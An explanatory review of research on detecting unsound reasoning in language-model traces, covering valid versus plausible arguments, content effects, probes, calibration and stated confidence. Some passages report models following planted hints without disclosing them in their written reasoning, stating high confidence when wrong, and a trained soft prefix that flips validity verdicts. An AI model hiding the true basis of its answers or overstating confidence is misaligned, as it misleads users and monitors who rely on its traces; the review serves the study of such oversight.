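# Detecting unsound reasoning in fluent model output: probes, external verifiers and adversarial readers

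## What unsound reasoning is, and how fluent text hides it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to how likely it is to come next. Developers have these models write out intermediate steps before answering, mainly because this improves the answers. The steps from one attempt at a problem form a *trace*, which researchers also call a chain of thought. A reader can check these steps, whether that reader is a student studying a worked solution, a referee reviewing a proof, or a second model monitoring the first. Each must tell sound arguments from unsound ones, but language models write both in equally competent prose.

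### Valid, sound, plausible, correct

An inference is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, so it can be valid even if its premises are false. Reasoning is *sound* if every inference in it is valid and its premises are true, which guarantees a true conclusion. A *correct final answer* only has to match the right answer, regardless of how the writer reached it.

Here are four attempts at dividing 51 by 3.

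| Attempt | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound | 51 is 30 + 21. 30 ÷ 3 = 10 and 21 ÷ 3 = 7. 10 + 7 = 17. | 17 |
| 2. Valid, with a false premise | 51 is 30 + 24. 30 ÷ 3 = 10 and 24 ÷ 3 = 8. 10 + 8 = 18. | 18 |
| 3. Invalid, with a true conclusion | 51 is a multiple of 3. Three times a whole number ends in 1 only if that number ends in 7. 17 ends in 7, so the answer is 17. | 17 |
| 4. Two errors that cancel | 51 is 30 + 24. 30 ÷ 3 = 10 and 24 ÷ 3 = 7. 10 + 7 = 17. | 17 |

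Every statement before the "so" in attempt 3 is true, but 7 and 27 also end in 7, and the same argument would support 27 equally well. In attempt 4, the first mistake makes the number being divided too large by 3, which should make the result too large by 1, but the second mistake subtracts that 1. A grader who knows only that the answer is 17 passes attempts 1, 3 and 4 and fails attempt 2, even though attempt 4 contains the same mistake as attempt 2 and another one.

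*Plausibility* is a property of a statement, not of the argument for it. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) calls a statement plausible if it is true in the real world, and its examples show how much this can differ from validity. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" consists of three true statements, but the third doesn't follow from the first two. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid (assuming that canines exist, as traditional logic does), even though its conclusion is false. People often accept arguments of the first kind because they believe the conclusion, and language models tend to make the same mistake.

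Models produce reasoning like that in attempts 3 and 4. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the flaws in a small model's correctly answered mathematics problems into six kinds. The most common is applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out that *x* is zero. The paper's examples of other kinds include reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes, and getting *x* = −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value is needed. The "miracle steps" of the title are places where the right expression appears although the derivation was not leading to it. One trace in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses a wrong input but then multiplies it by zero, so the error does not affect the answer.

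*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models reach right answers through unsound reasoning. Graduate students with competition experience read solutions that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models from early 2025, wrote for 146 olympiad-style problems. The models got 117 answers right, and the readers judged about half of those solutions sound. On the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right, but none of those solutions had sound reasoning.

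Newer models look much better. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step, but the argument for the answer depended on that step in only two. In one of these two, the model had to count the eigenvalues (characteristic numbers of a physical system) below 14 and wrongly inferred that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still correct.

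Some of the difference between the two studies' results is progress, but some comes from how they counted errors. Guo and colleagues' annotators rejected a solution for a logical gap or an unjustified conclusion, while Yeadon and colleagues marked a step as wrong only if it stated something false, and did not penalize omitted proofs. Traces also include false starts that are not part of the argument for the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how the steps in traces depend on one another, found that most errors play no part in deriving that answer. Of these unused errors, 40% were in an approach the model later dropped, and the model caught and corrected another third. Counting every trace that contains an error therefore overstates how many conclusions rest on bad reasoning.

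Even so, grading answers is not a reliable test of reasoning. On Yeadon and colleagues' data, a checker that flags a trace exactly when its final answer is wrong gets a balanced accuracy of 0.888 (the average of its success rates on flawed and on clean traces, where guessing gives 0.5), but it misses all 24 traces that reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning.

### How a model writes, and what training rewards

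A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are short words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and recomputes it at each layer, or stage, of the calculation. From the last hidden state it computes a score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Suppose the text ends in "10 + 7 =", and that "17" has a logit of 6, "18" has a logit of 4 and all other tokens have negligible probability. The difference of 2 is the *logit margin*. Each unit of margin multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so "17" is about 7.4 times as probable as "18", or 88% against 12%. The program then *samples* by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Users can also set it to take the most probable token every time. With sampling, the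 same model may write 17 on one run and 18 on the next, in otherwise identical sentences.

The program draws each token using only the probabilities, so whether a step follows from the earlier ones can affect the text only by changing those probabilities. The text doesn't show them, so a reader sees the same "17" whether it had a probability of 88% or 99.99%.

A model's probabilities come from training, which begins with learning to predict a very large body of existing text. For reasoning, developers then usually add *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Under *outcome supervision*, the score depends only on the final answer, so attempts 1, 3 and 4 in the table would all earn full reward, and training would make all three ways of working more likely. Under *process supervision*,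 each step gets its own score, usually from a second model trained on human marks for individual steps. Attempt 4 would lose credit twice, and attempt 2 would keep some credit.

Outcome supervision dominates because it is easy to automate, since a program can compare two numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that step-level marks are expensive and scarce. When Mang and colleagues instead trained a model by scoring whole solutions against a rubric for each problem, miracle steps fell by 71% compared with outcome-only training. With 1,024 tries per problem, the share of problems from a 2024 competition that the model could solve with checked reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

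### Whether the trace shows the computation

A reasoning trace is *faithful* if it reflects the computation in the hidden states that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a trace as faithful when information flows from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer, and unfaithful when it bypasses the written reasoning. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) suggest a simple test, changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes.

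There is good evidence that models take shortcuts. In several experiments that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews, researchers planted a hint in the question, and models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Mang and colleagues made their model answer without any working. For problems where it had earlier written a miracle step, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates 83% of the time, against 63% for problems where its solution had other flaws. This is consistent with the model getting the answer from somewhere other than the derivation, perhaps from memory. Gai and colleagues describe a trace on a multiple-choice question in which the model argues for option D but answers A. When they cut the trace off at various points and asked for an immediate answer, at least 92% of the replies were A, from the beginning of the trace onward.

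Faithfulness and soundness come apart in both directions. A bad argument can be a perfectly faithful record of bad reasoning, a case that *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts as faithful. And a model could arrive at a theorem by some opaque route and then write down a flawless proof of it. Someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true has no reason to mind. Someone reading the trace to find out what the system is up to has every reason. (The word has another use, too. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied documents, an "unfaithful" step is one that departs from the documents; 49.5% of traces with such a step still reached the right answer.)

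### Two ways to score a detector

A detector of unsound reasoning typically gives each trace a score, with higher scores meaning "more likely flawed". Researchers measure its quality by the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC), which is the chance that a random flawed trace scores above a random sound one. If two flawed traces score 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the flawed trace scores higher in three of the four possible flawed-sound pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

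The AUROC measures only how well scores rank the cases, so it doesn't depend on where anyone draws the line between "flawed" and "fine". Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It followed in half the cases, but the model answered YES in all of them, so its answers were useless for telling the two apart. Yet the margin by which its logit for YES exceeded its logit for NO was usually larger when the conclusion did follow, with an AUROC of 0.887. A monitor can also catch most flawed traces while ranking them poorly. One of the models that Yeadon and colleagues used as monitors caught 97.2% of the flawed traces by flagging nearly everything, and its AUROC was 0.473, a little worse than guessing.

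*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that attaches 80% to each of ten claims is well calibrated if eight of them turn out true, and overconfident if only five do. Scores can be well calibrated without having a high AUROC, and vice versa. Halving all four scores in the example above leaves the AUROC at 0.75, though 0.9 becomes 0.45. Conversely, the models in the physics study were right 65% of the time, so a forecaster who wrote "65% likely to be correct" beside every solution would be perfectly calibrated on that set but unable to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

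### What smooth prose leaves out

*Fluency* means correct grammar, the right vocabulary, and the customary phrases where an expert would put them. It is a property of the writing alone, but with human authors it used to be some evidence of the quality of the thinking. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) describe the "smell" by which experienced mathematicians judge a proof before checking it. People with poor mathematical judgement tend to leave enough surface problems to put a reader on guard. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science (*'Proof by intimidation'*) that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer, but that AI "has broken that signal."

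In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) observes that the parts of a proof a good author found hard keep some "natural friction", such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, or a paragraph that has plainly been through several drafts. Readers can use these signs to decide where to slow down. A model can polish them away and present the hard steps and the routine ones as equally easy. This is a working mathematician's observation, and nobody has measured it, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a similar problem in checking model output. It says that models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental problem that takes an expert a long time to find.

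Evenly polished prose reads the same over a strong step and a weak one, so the reader loses an easy hint about where to spend effort. Awkward writing was never a reliable sign of error, though. Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's last theorem to applause in 1993, and it took a reviewer to find the serious flaw in it. Polish is also no reason to assume that machine-written mathematics is usually wrong. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of ten published advances and identified no surviving confirmed substantive error in the principal results, although it leaves room for unresolved gaps.

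Information about whether a step is sound might still exist inside the model, whose hidden states and logits can differ between a secure step and a shaky one even when the sentences do not. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on hidden states, could then detect it, provided the model computed anything about the error. A system of fixed rules outside the model, such as a calculator or a proof assistant, doesn't depend on what the model computed, but somebody has to translate the argument into a form the rules apply to. The remaining option is for a second reader to derive the step independently. This requires neither the hidden states nor a translation, but the reader has to be good enough to get the step right without relying on the text.

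## Why probable text is not the same as sound text

Flagging the steps a model gave low probability would be the easiest way to search for errors, because the program already computes those probabilities. But they mainly measure *typicality*, which is how closely a text resembles what the model has learned to expect. The argument for this view is that training rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs. Valid reasoning and true conclusions usually occur together in written arguments, so a model can predict better by treating a plausible conclusion as a sign of a valid argument. Its probabilities will then partly reflect how plausible the conclusion is, rather than whether the reasoning is valid. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others.

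### What prediction rewards

In *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from existing text, the model's penalty at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, called the *cross-entropy loss*. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 70% of texts containing the words "the capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that gives the two cities 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest any split can achieve. A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% gives the correct answer more probability, but its average loss is 1.39 because the penalty is so large each time the next word is "Sydney".

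Some theorists define hallucination without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) studies hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, in a framework where a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it gives some probability to statements absent from Wikipedia.

Probable text is often sound as well. Text that contains "10 + 7 =" nearly always continues with 17, and for a long sum that appears nowhere in the training text, the only good way to predict the digits is to add. In proofs and worked solutions, the next line usually follows from the earlier ones, so training rewards valid continuations there too. When a model can carry out the inference, the sound step is normally also the probable one.

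Probable text and sound text can differ when a model can't carry out an inference and has an easier cue to rely on. *Why think step by step?* (2023) shows a simple version of this in language models trained on data about related variables and then asked for the probability of one variable given another. The worse a training setup was at capturing how the known variable changed the odds, the closer its models' estimates came to the overall frequency of each answer. By analogy, a model that can't work out whether a conclusion follows may rely on how often people assert it.

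The claim that validity and truth go together in text has the least support. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that most texts containing valid arguments start from true premises, so models see few valid arguments with false ones. That seems right for news articles and encyclopedias, but proofs by contradiction are a large exception, because they reason validly from a false assumption to a contradiction. How well the conjecture holds probably depends on how much mathematics the training data contains.

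### One meaning, many wordings

A model gives probabilities to tokens, and the probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.36. Adding tokens cannot raise the product, because no token's probability exceeds 1. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.12. A derivation with every step written out will therefore usually have a lower probability than a bare assertion of its result.

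A correct answer's probability can also be split among several wordings. Suppose the correct conclusion is *x* = 5, and the model might write "so *x* = 5", "hence *x* = 5" or "therefore *x* = 5", each with probability 0.15. It might also write "thus *x* = 7" with probability 0.30, and the remaining 0.25 is spread thinly over other answers. The most probable string is then wrong, even though the correct answer has a total probability of 0.45. Sampling would give *x* = 5 more often than *x* = 7, but always choosing the most probable token would produce "thus" and then *x* = 7.

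To get a probability for a meaning, one has to add up the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write this with a function B that assigns each string *z* to a class of answers, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" land in the same class:

P(class k | question) = sum of P(z | question) over all strings z with B(z) = k

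*Semantic confidence* is the probability of the most likely class, which is 0.45 in the example. Researchers can't list every string, so they estimate this probability by sampling many answers and counting how often the answers agree.

Adding up the probabilities of different wordings of an answer removes the effect of phrasing, but the total still doesn't measure soundness, because it includes every trace that ends in that answer. Three of the four attempts at 51 ÷ 3 in the previous section would count towards the semantic confidence in the answer 17, although only one of them was sound.

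### Content effects

In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. A *content effect* is a difference in accuracy that depends on what an argument is about rather than its logical form.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same problems to people and to language models of the time. The premises "all students read" and "some readers write essays" don't imply that some students write essays. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" gives an equally invalid argument, but people are much more likely to accept the essay version. The models showed the same bias, most often by calling an argument valid because its conclusion was believable.

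The effect was larger on harder tasks. Neither people nor models showed a significant effect on accuracy when they only had to infer from "puddles are bigger than seas" that seas are smaller than puddles. The effect was substantial for syllogisms and for the Wason selection task, in which one must choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". On the Wason task, people and several of the models did better when the rule described a realistic situation. These results fit the idea that people and models fall back on plausibility most when the inference is hard.

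Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the effect in ten open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They built 1,280 syllogisms from the 64 possible pairs of premise types and ten sets of nested terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half the syllogisms had conclusions that are true in the real world, half had false ones, and about 42% were valid. Two of the models, answering "valid" or "invalid" without written reasoning, had the following accuracy on the test portion.

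| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.5% | 90.8% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.0% | 97.1% |

The researchers define the content effect as the average advantage from having a conclusion that points towards the right verdict. With A for accuracy:

CE = ½ × [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

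For Qwen2.5-32B, this is half of 0.391 + 0.305, or 0.348. A value of 0 means plausibility makes no difference to accuracy, and 1 means it determines every verdict. Qwen3-14B has an effect of 0.213.

The same formula counts both rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions and accepting invalid arguments with true ones, but these mistakes matter differently when looking for unsound reasoning. Nearly all of Qwen3-14B's bias comes from the first, so as a checker it would raise false alarms butsel­dom pass an invalid argument because its conclusion was true. Qwen2.5-32B also passed about a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions, the same kind of argument as Attempt 3 in the division table.

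Writing out the reasoning helps a great deal. When the researchers told the models to think step by step, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. The exception was Qwen3-32B, where the effect was already small and stayed at about 0.06. Accuracy rose above 89% in all ten models. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only judge by plausibility. But most of the remaining effect in Qwen2.5-32B came from the more dangerous mistake, accepting invalid arguments with true conclusions. It still accepted about 13% of these, though it caught every invalid argument with a false conclusion.

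Tests for content effects are now standard. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition on syllogisms, divided each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the system's measured content effect, so a biased system scored below an unbiased one with the same accuracy (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026).

### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause in the hidden states. They took the hidden state at the last token before the model's verdict, averaged it over the arguments the model called valid, and subtracted the average over those it called invalid. The result is a *validity direction*. They computed a *plausibility direction* the same way, from a task where the model judged single statements true or false.

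*Cosine similarity* is the usual measure of how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the later layers of the two models above, the validity and plausibility directions had a similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.64. At a similarity of 0.6, moving a hidden state one unit along the plausibility direction also moves it 0.6 units along the validity direction. The researchers also compared the validity direction with directions from two control tasks, telling harmful requests from harmless ones and broader terms from narrower ones, and found similarities between −0.17 and 0.13.

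Adding the plausibility direction to the hidden states changed the models' judgements of validity, as expected if that overlap affects their verdicts. In nine of the ten models, adding it at one or more layers changed over 75% of verdicts from valid to invalid or from invalid to valid. In the tenth, the figure was about half. Models whose two directions were more similar also tended to have larger content effects. The content effect rose by about 0.056 for each 0.1 increase in similarity, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only ten models (95% interval 0.01 to 0.10).

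The researchers also reduced the bias. They subtracted the average hidden state in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's hidden state while it judged arguments. At the layer where this worked best, Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but its accuracy only rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. The errors depended much less on plausibility, but there were almost as many of them, so the bias can't fully explain this model's mistakes on syllogisms.

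The steering results may also be easy to over-interpret. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, so the two directions may overlap partly because both push the model towards agreeing. The control tasks don't fully exclude this, since calling one term broader than another isn't a form of agreement.

Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Chen placed a *soft prefix*, a short series of vectors that correspond to no readable words, before each syllogism, and trained the prefix to overturn verdicts the model had got right. On logical forms that were not used in training, with new wordings and rephrased prompts, the prefixes reversed 72% to 90% of the targeted verdicts in Qwen3.6-35B and 40% to 56% in Gemma 4 31B, two open models from 2026. Many of these reversals went from "valid" to "invalid", which no added information could justify,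 because extra premises never make a valid argument invalid. Yet the prefixes had mostly not altered anything specific to logic. Their main effect was a general preference for one answer. A direction that reverses validity verdicts could work in the same way. (The test used only a few logical forms, and an ordinary irrelevant phrase didn't have the same reliable effect, so this is evidence about deliberate interference more than everyday use.)

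There is also direct evidence that models keep logic somewhat separate from content. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Kim and colleagues, who traced the parts of a model that handle syllogisms and found a mechanism that doesn't depend on content but is entangled with the model's knowledge of the world. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) used 10,720 short arguments built from conditional rules, half of them valid, with everyday or invented words. At each layer, they searched for the smallest set of directions in the hidden state that let the model keep judging the arguments correctly. Two of 4,096 dimensions were enough in a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, and one of 3,840 was enough in Gemma-4-12B.

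When Kean and Boix-Adsera removed only those dimensions, the models' accuracy on the arguments fell to about chance. Factual knowledge, working memory and multiplication mostly survived. The models' next-token probabilities on ordinary text, in this case encyclopedia articles, also hardly changed. The result held for arguments that used invented words too, where no conclusion is more plausible than another.

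This counts against the idea that a model's judgement of validity is only a judgement of plausibility. It doesn't contradict the content effects, because these arguments took one step and their conclusions were mostly neither believable nor absurd, so belief and logic had little chance to conflict. If a model can lose its ability to judge arguments while predicting prose about as well as before, the probabilities it gives to ordinary prose depend very little on that ability, which makes it harder to read soundness from them. But encyclopedia articles contain few deductions, and the probabilities in a proof might depend on that ability much more.

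### When probabilities are calibrated over meanings

Typicality can still be informative if a model's semantic confidence is well calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues have a theory of when to expect such calibration.

Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording of its favourite answer on those questions. If we treat each answer as just right or wrong, lowering the confidence to 60% reduces the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining tends to find such easy improvements, so few should remain in a pretrained model. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

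To make the adjustment, though, the model has to lower the probability of the first token of "It's Paris" before it has written anything, so it needs some internal estimate of what its answer will be. The theory's main prediction is therefore that a pretrained model will be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't tell which answer is correct. The researchers say that part of the argument is proved and part is conjecture.

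More than 650 experiments tested the prediction on models with up to 72 billion parameters, using four sets of mathematics and trivia questions and sampling 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters.

Step-by-step reasoning broke the calibration on mathematics problems. A model can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before doing the work, which is why the work is useful. Pretrained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often led the others only modestly. So the theory supports trusting the probabilities of short, immediate answers, but not those of long traces, where unsound reasoning can go unnoticed.

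The guarantee also holds only for questions that resemble the training text. The researchers expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If 30% of the answers in the training text gave Sydney as Australia's capital, a model that answered "Sydney" 30% of the time would match the text perfectly but still be wrong each time it gave that answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that calibration can even require errors. They divide all plausible texts into acceptable ones and errors, and turn the model into a classifier that accepts a text if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They then test this classifier on an equal mixture of training text and random errors. The share of the model's own output that is wrong satisfies

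error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − (acceptable texts ÷ errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the share of training text that they make up. Pretraining keeps δ small because, whenever the two differ, scaling the probabilities of those texts up or down would reduce the loss.

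Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text and a model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, falls just below it, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the test mixture. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives the model an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%. A model could avoid these errors by always declining to answer, but then it would no longer match text in which people state birthdays.

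An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that such errors come from writing one token at a time, since people also speak one word at a time. Its theorem applies to any model that fits a probability distribution to text, however the model produces its output.

The theorem allows any definition of error, so we can count every text with an invalid inference as one. The minimum error rate is much lower for these errors than for errors about birthdays, because validity follows rules that a model can learn, while birthdays follow no pattern. The better a model separates valid from invalid arguments, the lower that minimum is. The bound is also uninformative when acceptable texts are about as numerous as errors, which may be the case here because there are a great many ways to write out a sound argument. The result does show that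 fitting text well doesn't prevent errors where the model can't tell good text from bad.

### What changes after training on checked answers

Much of the training after pretraining does not reward a model for matching the frequency of text. Under outcome supervision, a correct answer that few people would write can become the model's most probable one. This weakens the argument that a model trained to predict text will favor typical text.

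Training a model to favour better answers also removes the reason to expect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the small model Mistral-7B. The pretrained version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version with extra training on example answers, which also uses the cross-entropy loss. The third version, with additional training to favour the better of two answers, was badly calibrated. Across their experiments, models trained to favour better answers were typically overconfident.

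Training a model to reason does not entirely remove its bias toward probable text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) introduced a way to measure this bias using tasks such as shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Each coded message has one right answer, and the decoding procedure is the same whether or not that answer is a likely English sentence. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on the same kind of task. o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was highly probable text and 47% when it was very improbable, and it used more tokens on the improbable ones. Models have improved greatly since o1, so these figures are of historical interest, but they show that the effect can persist after a change in what training rewards.

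More recent models still guess when they shouldn't. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions, and told them that declining to answer would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer. Under that rule, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. All four gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by declining every question, and the same was true when declining earned 90%. The researchers blame the way developers choose between models, because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that declines when uncertain.

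Those questions test knowledge, but rewarding right answers affects reasoning in a similar way. After such training, a step is probable if similar steps tended to appear in attempts that reached the right answer. This is a better guide to soundness than frequency in web text, because bad steps often lead to wrong answers. But an error that doesn't change the final answer, like those in attempt 4, can also become very probable.

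## What stated confidence and repeated agreement measure

If the probability of a text is a poor indicator of its soundness, one can instead ask the model to state its confidence, or ask it the same question several times and check whether the answer changes. Neither method requires access to hidden states, and both detect some errors reasonably well. They fail on errors that a model makes every time, and on unsound reasoning that ends in a correct answer.

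### What the signals are about

*Stated confidence* is a number or phrase that a model writes when someone asks how likely its answer is to be right, such as "90%" or "almost certain". *Self-rated truth*, often written P(True), comes from showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and reading off the probability of the token "True". *Agreement among samples* is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. A common variant, *semantic entropy*, groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. If p is the share of answers in a group:

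semantic entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all groups)

Ten identical answers give 0, while five of one answer and five of another give 0.69.

Stated confidence and repeated agreement describe the answer, not the reasoning behind it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats a response as a trace, an answer and a confidence, and defines the confidence as the model's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. By that definition, high confidence in 17 as the answer to 51 ÷ 3 would be justified even if the reasoning was unsound, because 17 is correct.

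Stated confidence can reveal unsound reasoning only if it falls when a step doesn't follow, even when the model is sure of the answer for some other reason. Self-rated truth would have to apply to each inference, not only to the result. Agreement would have to be lower for unsound steps than for sound ones. That is often a fair assumption, because a model can make many different errors, but it fails when the model makes the same error consistently.

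Most research on these signals tests whether they predict a correct answer, which is easier than detecting unsound reasoning. The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Confidence can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, so studies usually also report AUROC, which in this setting is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

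### How well stated confidence tracks correctness

Models that reason at length state their confidence more accurately than models that don't. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions built on the same underlying models. The reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, one of them had a calibration error of 0.042, against 0.129 for its ordinary counterpart, although their accuracy was almost the same. Calibration improved as the reasoning trace went on and got worse when the researchers removed the parts where the model backtracked or tried alternatives.

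*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability of being correct averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, found that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

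The results are weaker for separating right answers from wrong ones, and for logic. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports overconfidence on logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test.

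In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving each problem. On mathematics, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.500, which is equivalent to guessing, to 0.791 after it wrote a solution. On logic puzzles, however, its calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472, so its confidence became less accurate once it had an argument to look at. GPT-5.4 improved on the same puzzles, so this isn't a general rule, but Claude's result gives some reason to doubt that a model will notice the flaws in its own deductions.

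One explanation is that stated confidence partly measures how committed a model is to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. The models learned only afterwards that they could either show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without long reasoning, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for ratings in words and 0.20 for numerical ratings, but only about 0.02 for the probability the model gave to its chosen option.

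That difference alone proves little, because if a model declines whenever its confidence is low, its confidence will predict the decision well even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence explained by the option probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to its answer, but it predicted whether the answer was right barely better than chance. Stated confidence also predicted commitment better than correctness in four reasoning models. This is consistent with reasoning models' better calibration, because models commit to correct answers more often than to wrong ones, so a measure of commitment also carries some information about correctness.

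Recent models can still be confident when they are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a small company study, tested six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, on questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents. With the whole folder to search, the models answered 67.5% to 80.5% of the questions correctly, and Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. In a separate chart-reading quiz, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 97.8 out of 100, but only 84.3% of its answers were right. These errors aren't a measure of bad reasoning, because some may come from failing to find a document or misreading a chart, and an audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on its automatic grader.

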